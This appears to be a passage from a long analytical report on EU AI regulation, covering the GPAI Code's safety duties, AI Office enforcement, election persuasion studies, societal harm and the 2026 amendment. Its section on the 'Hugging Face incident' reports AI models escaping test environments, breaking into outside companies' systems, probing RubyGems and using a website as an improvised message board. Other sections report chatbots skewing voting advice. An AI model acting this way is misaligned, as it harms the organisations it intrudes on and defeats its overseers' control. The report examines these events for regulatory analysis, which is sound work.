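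These criteria address much of the objection about Llama 3.3, at least in principle. They also suit AI agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. Uuk reports that the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service, thinks autonomy and tool use could decide whether a model is designated. A smaller model that can operate a bank account and a web browser may deserve more attention than a larger one that only writes text.

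### The safety duties and the GPAI Code

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from its development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. And they must protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack, since someone who stole the model could remove its safeguards.

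The Act says little about how to do any of this. The GPAI Code, published on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with contributions from nearly 1,000 stakeholders. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the much longer chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

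The safety chapter requires signatories to examine four specified risks for every such model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack, or makes an attack much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale or sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
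- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For biological risk, a developer might write a scenario in which an amateur tries to produce a known virus. The developer would test whether the model provides steps that the amateur could not find elsewhere, perhaps by comparing people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. It would then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and compare the result with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and tests again. It may release the model only once it judges every systemic risk acceptable, and it sends the AI Office a report explaining that judgement.

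The developer sets the acceptable level of risk itself, an arrangement Laux and colleagues criticised in the rules for high-risk systems. The Code constrains this choice more than Article 9 does, because the developer must set measurable criteria in advance and the AI Office sees them. This would make it awkward for a company to raise its risk tolerance shortly before a profitable launch.

Some companies' safety policies include "marginal-risk" clauses, which indicate that the company may consider releasing a riskier model if competitors have already released unsafe ones. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model adds little danger when others are available. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. According to Uuk, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable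 evidence and procedural safeguards.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already shown to comply or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The public learns much less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

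### Risks to fundamental rights and society

The Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights and society as well as public health and security, but the Code does not treat them equally. Signatories must always analyse the four specified risks. They must also look for others, and an appendix suggests candidates such as risks to privacy, non-discrimination, mental health and democratic processes. A signatory must fully analyse one of these only if it concludes that its model poses that risk at a systemic level.

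An earlier draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. When the drafters made this assessment optional in March 2025, members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that protecting rights and democracy was becoming voluntary.

The difference has practical reasons. Before anyone uses a model, a laboratory can test whether it helps someone make a nerve agent. Discrimination depends more on how a customer uses the model, so the same model may treat applicants unfairly in a recruitment tool and do no harm in a recipe app. Equality law and the Act's high-risk rules also cover the recruitment tool.

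A general-purpose model can pass the same bias to every recruitment tool built on it, and each start-up sees only its own product. Only the model's developer could find the problem once and fix it for everyone. Such bias looks very much like an effect that spreads "at scale across the value chain". The difficulty of measuring it is a weak reason to let developers decide whether to examine it closely, since the Code requires them to assess harmful manipulation, which is also hard to measure.

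### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. As with the Transparency Code, signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission has indicated that companies that have not signed may face closer scrutiny.

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules in particular. As of January 2026, the large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, had not signed.

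The complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis, because the Act never mentions outside evaluators or model reports by those names. But a code that only repeated the Act would have been useless. Meta also has to evaluate its most capable models with or without a code. Google signed while warning about trade secrets and slower approvals, so signing does not mean a company agrees with everything in the Code.

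### The first information requests

Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel in the meantime. But according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, its members were appointed on 1 June 2026, so the panel had no members for the first ten of those twelve months.

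The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and procedural rules followed on 10 August. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules cover how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses outside experts, and how companies can respond to preliminary findings before a fine.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

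Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or AI, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Some leading developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then risks a fine.

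The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on others' models. The start-up can now report its supplier if the supplier refuses to provide the required documentation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

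These cases concern two of the Code's four specified risks, cyber offence and loss of control. They also put the AI Office under pressure within weeks of it receiving its powers. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post and called on the Office to be more proactive (reported by the Chinese business outlet Yicai in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

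OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that it had not formally reported another case, which independent security researchers made public in September. The researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online store of software components, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

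Whether OpenAI had to report these cases depends on what counts as a "serious incident". The Act's general definition, written for AI systems, lists outcomes such as death, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. An agent that probes a website without doing damage may cause none of these. The GPAI Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report them. A failed attempt might still not qualify.

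*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future incidents may not be. That would be a poor result for a rule meant to give early warning, because an escape that does no damage can reveal the same weakness as one that does. Regulators would want to know about it before a harmful escape occurs.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

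On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that developers should "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the spokesperson also raised the possibility of recalling models from the market, the Act's most severe measure. The warning was based on the assumption that the Act applies to what happened, but lawyers disagree about whether it does.

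The wording of the Act supports those who doubt that it covers models still in development. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still used for research or prototyping. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation built around the moment of "placing on the market". A model that breaks into a company from a laboratory may never have been placed on the market.

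The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Article 55 supports this reading by requiring providers to address risks that may stem from a model's development, sale and use. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the research exemption. That exclusion may not help much here, since the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for the models to attack Hugging Face.

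The Commission's position seems strongest for models that are already on sale or that a company later releases. A provider that ignored an escape during testing could hardly claim to have assessed the risk of losing control of the model. The position is weakest for a model that the company never releases. Such a model could do as much damage as a released one if it escaped, so the narrower reading, if right, leaves a gap in the law.

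### From requests to formal proceedings

The European Commission held a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

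On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies. If it opens proceedings, the companies will probably challenge its reading of the research exemption, and the EU courts may have to settle the question.

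The AI Office has few people for this work. Earlier in 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Benifei told Soares that the Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. By October the Commission faced wider criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

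More staff would not solve every problem. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company facing a restriction can say it has shut the model down and is now using a different one. He would prefer measures that prevent the next incident, such as keeping models off the internet until their developer has fixed the safety problem.

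## Individual, collective and societal harm

Some harms from AI, unlike the Hugging Face break-in, have no identifiable victim that could investigate and complain. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three kinds by whose interest is set back. Her example is biased facial recognition, but a hiring tool works just as well. Suppose the tool gives low scores to people with gaps in their CVs, and so ranks many capable mothers too low.

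- Individual harm: one mother who would have done the job well does not get an interview.
- Collective harm: this is the sum of the harms to all the mothers whom the tool ranked too low. They may be complete strangers to each other.
- Societal harm: equal opportunity suffers. Everyone has an interest in it, including men and people who never apply for these jobs.

Societal harm can remain after much of the collective harm has been repaired. If the tool's maker compensated every mother the tool had ranked too low, other women might still have concluded that a career break was too risky. The distinction also matters in court, where a rejected mother may have a claim but a man who wants mothers to have a fair chance usually does not. One could still object that only people can suffer harm, so societal harm is just collective harm counted more widely. The objection has some force, because an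 interest in living in a fair society is still an interest that people have.

### Why nobody may complain

Smuha describes three reasons why individual rights protect society poorly. People often don't know that a system has harmed them (the knowledge gap problem). If they do know, their own loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit (the threshold problem). They may also have agreed to the practice because they gain from it (the egocentrism problem). For example, someone may give an app her data in return for a free service, and the app's owner may then use the data to manipulate other voters.

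Societal harm also tends to appear late and to have many contributors. If 50 employers use the same biased tool, no single employer has closed the labour market to mothers, and each can blame the other 49 or the tool's maker. Smuha compares this to pollution, where the smoke from one factory may be fairly harmless but the combined smoke from a whole region is harmful.

### One vote in a thousand

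Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users who can vote, and its answers lead one in a thousand of them to switch from party B to party A. That moves 50,000 votes. Each switch takes a vote from B and gives one to A, so the gap between the parties changes by 100,000.

This would happen if one user in ten asked for voting advice and one in a hundred of those switched parties as a result. The first figure is realistic. AlgoSoc reported a survey of over 1,000 Dutch citizens in which about one in ten said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice.

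Each conversation would look harmless. Out of every 1,000 users, 999 would vote as they would have done anyway, and the other one might be happy with her choice. An experiment would struggle to detect the effect too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ in a party's vote share p, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers who compare two random groups of voters need about this many people in each group:

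n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

With p at 50% and δ at 0.1 percentage points, n is about 3.9 million. Testing the chatbot itself is much easier. Researchers can ask it for advice on behalf of many invented voters and count which parties it recommends. This can reveal a skew in the recommendations, but not how many votes the skew changes.

The 50,000 switched votes are not necessarily a harm. If the chatbot gave people accurate information about B's tax plans and they changed their minds, it improved the election. Smuha's definition requires a wrongful setback, so it would cover votes switched by false or secretly slanted answers.

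### What the persuasion experiments found

Two large studies published in December 2025 suggest that one voter in a thousand is a modest assumption. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the one in *Nature*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved the most. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

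*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points out of 100 compared with a control group, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination would move it by 15.9. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

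In the study, tailoring the arguments to the person added only about 0.4 points, while telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3. Rules that restrict personal targeting therefore do not cover the stronger technique. The team also trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose more persuasive replies, which raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Training a model of that size takes less than a tenth of the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

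More persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use real information, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

Skilled human opponents give people little extra protection against AI persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Its lead over debaters who had further coaching disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which suggests that the advantage comes from supplying more information faster.

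None of these experiments measured votes in a real election. The participants were paid, and the chatbots had instructions to persuade them. Outside a study, people can close the chat, and they also hear from the other side.

### Chatbots as voting aids

An ordinary chatbot may favour a political party without being instructed to. The Dutch data protection authority tested this before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot the policy preferences of 1,500 invented voters and asked for the three best-matching parties, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). It then compared the answers with those of two established Dutch voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer.

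Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that chatbots giving voting advice chose either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for the alliance. Some parties, such as the Christian Democrats, hardly ever came first, even for invented voters who agreed with them on everything.

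The direction of the skew varies by country. In Denmark, researchers tested popular chatbots with questions from the 2022 election and found them centrist or left of centre (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). Search engines can be skewed too. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) found that search results before the 2024 European elections mentioned far-right parties and politicians more than polls, past results or media coverage would predict. This variation seems to come more from accidents of data and design than from a plan, which is a problem for any rule that depends on intent.

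The best evidence in the chatbots' favour comes from Germany. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the survey answers of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election. The answers covered taxes, immigration and climate policy, and how important each issue was to the voter. The researchers then scored how well each party matched each voter:

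congruence = −Σ (importance × |voter's position − party's position|)

A party that matches a voter perfectly on every issue scores 0. If a voter places herself at 4 on the 11-point immigration scale and gives the issue the maximum importance of 5, a party at 9 loses 25 points.

Gemini recommended a better match to a slim majority of voters than the party they had chosen. Its advice risked a worse match in just over 10% of cases. People with little interest in politics or less formal education gained the most. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a model based on expert ratings of the parties did, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Advice can therefore help most of the people who follow it and still distort the overall result. Three issues are also a weak basis for choosing a party.

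Political skew in a chatbot is more worrying than a newspaper's open endorsement of a party, because people expect a chatbot to be neutral and nobody else sees the conversation. Readers know where a newspaper stands, and its rivals can answer it. The comparison is still a good reason for regulators to look for hidden skew instead of treating all political influence as harm.

### What the Act offers

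Smuha thinks lawmakers should borrow from environmental law. Under that law, developers of large projects have to assess the environmental effects and let the public comment, an EU agency publishes independent data, and people can request information or challenge decisions without proving a personal loss. She found little of this in the 2021 draft of the AI Act, but the final Act contains more.

The draft AI Act would have banned manipulation only if it caused physical or psychological harm. Article 5 now covers any significant harm, including harm to a group. But the ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that favours one political party because of its training data.

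The ban on social scoring applies when someone rates people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment that is either unrelated to the context the data came from or out of proportion to the behaviour. For example, an employer would violate the ban by rejecting applicants because they returned library books late, but probably not by ranking applicants by predicted sales, even if the prediction is biased.

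Article 27 is the Act's closest equivalent to an environmental impact assessment. Before they first use a high-risk system, some deployers must set out which groups it may affect, what harm it could do to their fundamental rights, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that uses the hiring tool would have to do the assessment, but a supermarket chain would not.

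The public has no right to comment on these assessments, and only public authorities have to put a summary in the EU database. Each deployer assesses only its own use, so a hundred councils could each find a tolerable effect on mothers even if the combined effect on the labour market were serious. The duty to carry out the assessments starts in December 2027, with the other high-risk rules.

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, which largely solves the threshold problem. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not give the complainant a right to go to court if the authority does not act.

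Article 110 lets consumer organisations enforce the Act through representative actions. An approved organisation can ask a court to stop a breach without proving that any consumer lost money, although compensation still depends on consumers' losses. Job applicants probably can't benefit, because these actions protect people as consumers.

Complaints and representative actions require someone to have broken a rule. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), identifies this as a gap. Lawful design choices, such as how a system ranks or recommends items, can gradually change behaviour across a population without giving a regulator a reason to act.

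### How the Digital Services Act differs

The DSA makes the largest platforms and search engines look for harm to society directly, whether or not anyone has complained.

| | AI Act, high-risk systems | DSA, largest platforms and search engines |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The provider and some deployers | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| What they examine | One system and its intended purpose | The whole service, including its algorithms and how people use it |
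| Which harms count | Health, safety and fundamental rights | These and elections, public debate, public security and mental well-being |
| Outside check | For most Annex III uses, none before sale | An independent audit every year |
| What others can see | A database entry | Published reports on risks and countermeasures; data for approved researchers |

In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings under these duties against TikTok over its handling of election risks, after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election.

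The DSA has weaknesses of its own. Platforms assess themselves and have considerable freedom to choose countermeasures. The law is also hard to apply to chatbots, because the EU wrote it for services that spread users' content or search the web. A chatbot with a search function might count as a search engine, but one that answers only from its training data is harder to classify.

Kommerskollegium recommends making better use of the AI Act and the DSA instead of adding new legislation, through improved access to data, better risk assessment tools and stronger supervision. This is sensible where a duty already exists, but it would do less for harms that neither law covers. The number of such harms varies by subject.

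### Elections

Annex III covers AI that is "intended to be used" to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) argues that the need to show intent makes it very difficult to bring any system under this entry. The EU AI Act's *Recital 62* justifies the entry by citing interference with the right to vote and damage to democracy, reasons that apply equally to a chatbot that skews an election by accident.

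According to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the Commission's draft guidelines classify the AI-based targeting of political advertisements as high-risk. They exclude chatbots that refuse to give voting advice or provide only neutral information. They also exclude tools that generate campaign material, because voters are not directly exposed to them. General chatbots that recommend parties are difficult to classify, since their providers can say that they intended only a general assistant. The Dutch authority wants systems that give voting advice to meet the high-risk requirements, and has asked providers to stop their chatbots from giving it in the meantime.

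A separate EU regulation on political advertising requires advertisements to show who paid for them and restricts targeting based on personal data. Most of it has applied since October 2025, and it could cover a campaign's own persuasion chatbot. The GPAI Code also makes developers of the most capable models examine the risk of large-scale manipulation. But no rule clearly requires the provider of a stand-alone chatbot to measure whether its voting advice favours a party, although the Dutch test shows that this is possible.

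### AI companions

A companion app must tell users that it is AI and must not exploit people's age, disability or social situation in ways that cause significant harm. Uuk reports that the AI Act Service Desk thinks the bans on manipulation may require safeguards in the design of AI agents, which would presumably include companions that act on their users' behalf. The high-risk list does not name companion apps. An app that infers emotions from the user's voice will count as high-risk emotion recognition, but one that infers them from typed messages will not, because the content of a message is not biometric data.

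Data-protection law has had more effect so far than the AI Act. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million, partly because it lacked proper age checks. The Digital Services Act's duties to protect minors and mental well-being can also apply when a companion chatbot is part of a very large platform.

These laws work best when a company has mistreated a particular user. Suppose an AI companion makes each of 10 million adults slightly less inclined to see friends. The users may enjoy the conversations and not want to complain, which Smuha calls the egocentrism problem. Clubs and neighbourhoods could still lose members, including people others relied on. No EU rule requires the maker of a stand-alone companion to study that effect.

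### Jobs

Employers and applicants are both quickly adopting AI in recruitment, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). The Act's high-risk rules address the fairness of tools that assess applicants, not the number of jobs available.

EU equality law already recognises discrimination without an identified victim. In the *Feryn* case of 2008, a Belgian employer had said publicly that he would not hire people of Moroccan origin. The Court of Justice held that the statement was itself direct discrimination, because it would deter people from applying. This reasoning is less useful against a biased hiring tool, because there is no public statement to reveal the bias.

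Other EU laws require employers to consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies, whatever the cause. They also give people who work through digital platforms extra rights when automated systems manage them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement the platform-work rules. None of this requires a developer to estimate how many jobs its model will replace, or employers to check what happens when most of them use the same hiring tool.

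The Act's gap on job losses is easier to defend than its gap on hiring tools shared by many employers. Someone who assesses a translation program for safety can do nothing about translators' incomes, which governments can address through taxes, training and welfare. But bias in a shared hiring tool is a product defect, so product law could deal with it.

### Energy use

Energy use resembles the voting example because each person's contribution is tiny. If a question to a chatbot uses 0.3 watt-hours, in line with figures that Google and OpenAI gave in 2025, someone who asks ten questions a day uses about 1.1 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly enough for one load of washing. Fifty million such users would use about 55 gigawatt-hours a year, as much as some 15,000 households. Training the model and generating video would add to this.

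The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use, but the public has no right to see the figures, and energy-efficient design remains largely voluntary. Other EU law does more. Operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts must report their energy and water use, and the EU's emissions trading system caps the total emissions of power plants and heavy industry, regardless of who buys the electricity.

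The emissions cap can be enforced without a victim or a complaint, much as Smuha recommends for AI. It does not cover emissions from a model that a company trains and runs in Texas for users in Europe. No EU rule limits the energy an AI system may use or requires a provider to tell customers how much energy their questions use.

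## Costs, delay and the 2026 amendment

EU law requires the EU's own measures to be proportionate. Under the usual test, a duty must be able to achieve its aim, be no stricter than necessary, and not impose a burden that is excessive compared with its benefit. Requiring an outside audit of every spam filter would fail this test, but requiring one for every surgical robot could pass. The Act's tiers apply this principle in advance by placing the heaviest duties on the uses that legislators consider most dangerous.

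The amending regulation makes requirements proportionate to the size of the firm as well as to risk. According to its recitals, growing companies struggle with paperwork much as small ones do. Proportionality to size is harder to reconcile with a law based on risk, because a company with 12 employees can sell a hiring tool that ranks a million applicants.

### The case for relief

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe had fallen behind America in productivity largely because it was weak in digital technology, and that regulation made this worse. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. A large American company can afford lawyers to deal with them all, but a European start-up often can't.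 A year later Draghi said the Act's first bans had caused no major complications, but he proposed pausing the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood.

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" for two years on the obligations for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules. A Commission spokesperson replied the next day that there would be no pause, but on 19 November the Commission proposed a pause for high-risk systems.

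Months later, the technical standards were still missing. The law firm Cooley describes this as the main reason for postponing the rules on Annex III systems. A company that built its testing around its own reading of "sufficiently representative" data might have had to start again once a standard appeared. The missing standards are the strongest argument for delay, because companies were not to blame for them.

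The broader competitiveness argument is weaker. The high-risk rules have never applied, so complying with them cannot have caused Europe's lag, although the prospect of them may have deterred some investors. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in 2024 that Europe's fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting talent explain the lag better than digital regulation does. Draghi's report also gives several of these causes.

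### What compliance might cost

The best-known estimates date from 2021 and concern the draft Act.

| Estimate | Figure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Commission: provider's cost for one high-risk system | €9,000–14,500 | The system costs €170,000 to develop; a new quality management system is extra |
| Study for the Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank: new quality management system | €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year | The firm has no such system yet |
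| Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act: whole economy | €31 billion over five years | High compliance costs across much of the AI industry |

The Center for Data Innovation also warned that a small firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. The €400,000 is roughly the top of the CEPS range (€330,000) plus a year's maintenance (€71,400). The 40% follows if the firm's profit is normally 10% of its turnover.

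Researchers who had worked on the CEPS study objected that this treated an upper estimate as typical. Many firms already have a quality management system, and a firm without one can spread the cost over several products. The study's highest figure for compliance costs, 17% of investment, applied only to high-risk systems whose makers weren't already doing any of the required work. If a tenth of AI investment goes into high-risk systems, compliance would cost at most 1.7% of the total.

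The result therefore depends heavily on how many systems are high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15%. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 business uses of AI and found 18% to be high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear. In the unclear cases, a firm may have to pay for legal advice just to learn that it has no further duties.

None of these figures measures what firms have spent on complying with the high-risk rules or subtracts the benefits, such as preventing discrimination through testing. They do support the complaint about small firms. A quality management system costing €193,000 would take nearly 10% of annual turnover at a firm with a turnover of €2 million, but only about 0.1% at one with €200 million.

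The Commission promised savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers a wider package that includes changes to data-protection law. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026), those changes were still held up in the Council on 1 July, after the Parliament and Council had adopted the AI amendment.

### The case against delay

In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called on the Commission to halt the wider package, which they considered the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They object to delay mainly because these systems already affect people. An applicant whom a biased tool rejects in early 2027 will have none of the protection she would have had under the original timetable.

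The harm can also outlast the 16-month delay, because a later start date lets more systems qualify for the exemption for those already on sale. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have needed a conformity assessment under the old date, but may not need one under the new date.

Delay also rewards firms that did not prepare. Suppose one company that sells hiring tools spent €200,000 on testing and documentation to be ready by August 2026, while a competitor spent nothing. The competitor can now charge less. Both companies have also learned that an EU deadline may move, so they have less reason to prepare for the next one.

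Defenders of the delay can reply that equality and data-protection law still protect applicants, and that a deadline means little if a country has no authority to enforce it. But equality law usually helps only someone who suspects discrimination. And some of the postponed duties need no technical standard, such as an employer's duty to tell applicants that it uses AI to rank them. The EU's data protection authorities suggested in January 2026 that legislators consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency, but the final text postpones these along with the technical requirements. The good reasons for delaying the technical requirements did not justify delaying notices to applicants.

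### What the legislators changed

The Parliament and the Council rejected or tightened several of the Commission's proposals, so accounts written before July 2026 often describe rules that never became law.

| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules | Start once the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, ready or not |
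| Systems that providers exempt from the high-risk category | No registration | Shorter registration |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Looser test for most of the new uses | Only where "strictly necessary" |
| AI literacy | Duty moves from firms to the Commission and member states | Firms keep a weaker duty |
| Marking by generators already on sale | Grace period until February 2027 | Grace period until 2 December 2026 |
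| Sexual images made without consent | No ban | Ban |

Fixed dates give firms certainty, but they bring back the original problem if the standards are late again. The negotiators struggled most over AI in products that already have their own safety laws, and this delayed a deal expected in late April until 7 May. They moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where another product law protects people equally well, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice.

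**Small and mid-sized firms.** Several concessions for small firms now extend to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These firms may use the simplified documentation form, and outside assessors must accept it. Small firms without partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management system, an option previously limited to firms with fewer than ten employees. This relief is well aimed, since quality management was the largest cost in the CEPS study. Every provider must still be rigorous enough for its system to comply, which partly answers the worry about a tiny company with a million applicants.

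**Sensitive data.** The wider exception for bias checks lets a city council use sensitive data to test whether its system for scoring permit applications disadvantages an ethnic group. The council must first establish that artificial or anonymised data would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. It may not give other parties access to the data, which seems to make it difficult to hire an outside auditor. The article does not oblige the council to make these checks.

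**AI literacy.** Firms previously had to do their best to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently. They must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An authority would probably struggle to prove a breach unless a firm had done nothing.

For the AI systems that it alone supervises, the AI Office can now enter and seal business premises in the EU, make a company's promises legally binding, and recover its enforcement costs when it finds a breach. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that refuse to cooperate. The amending regulation entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but these are subject to the ordinary budget procedure, so extra staff are not guaranteed.

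Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, defended the amendment as providing legal certainty while preserving the Act's architecture. That description fits the text, which keeps every tier, but its rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

### The ban on sexual images made without consent

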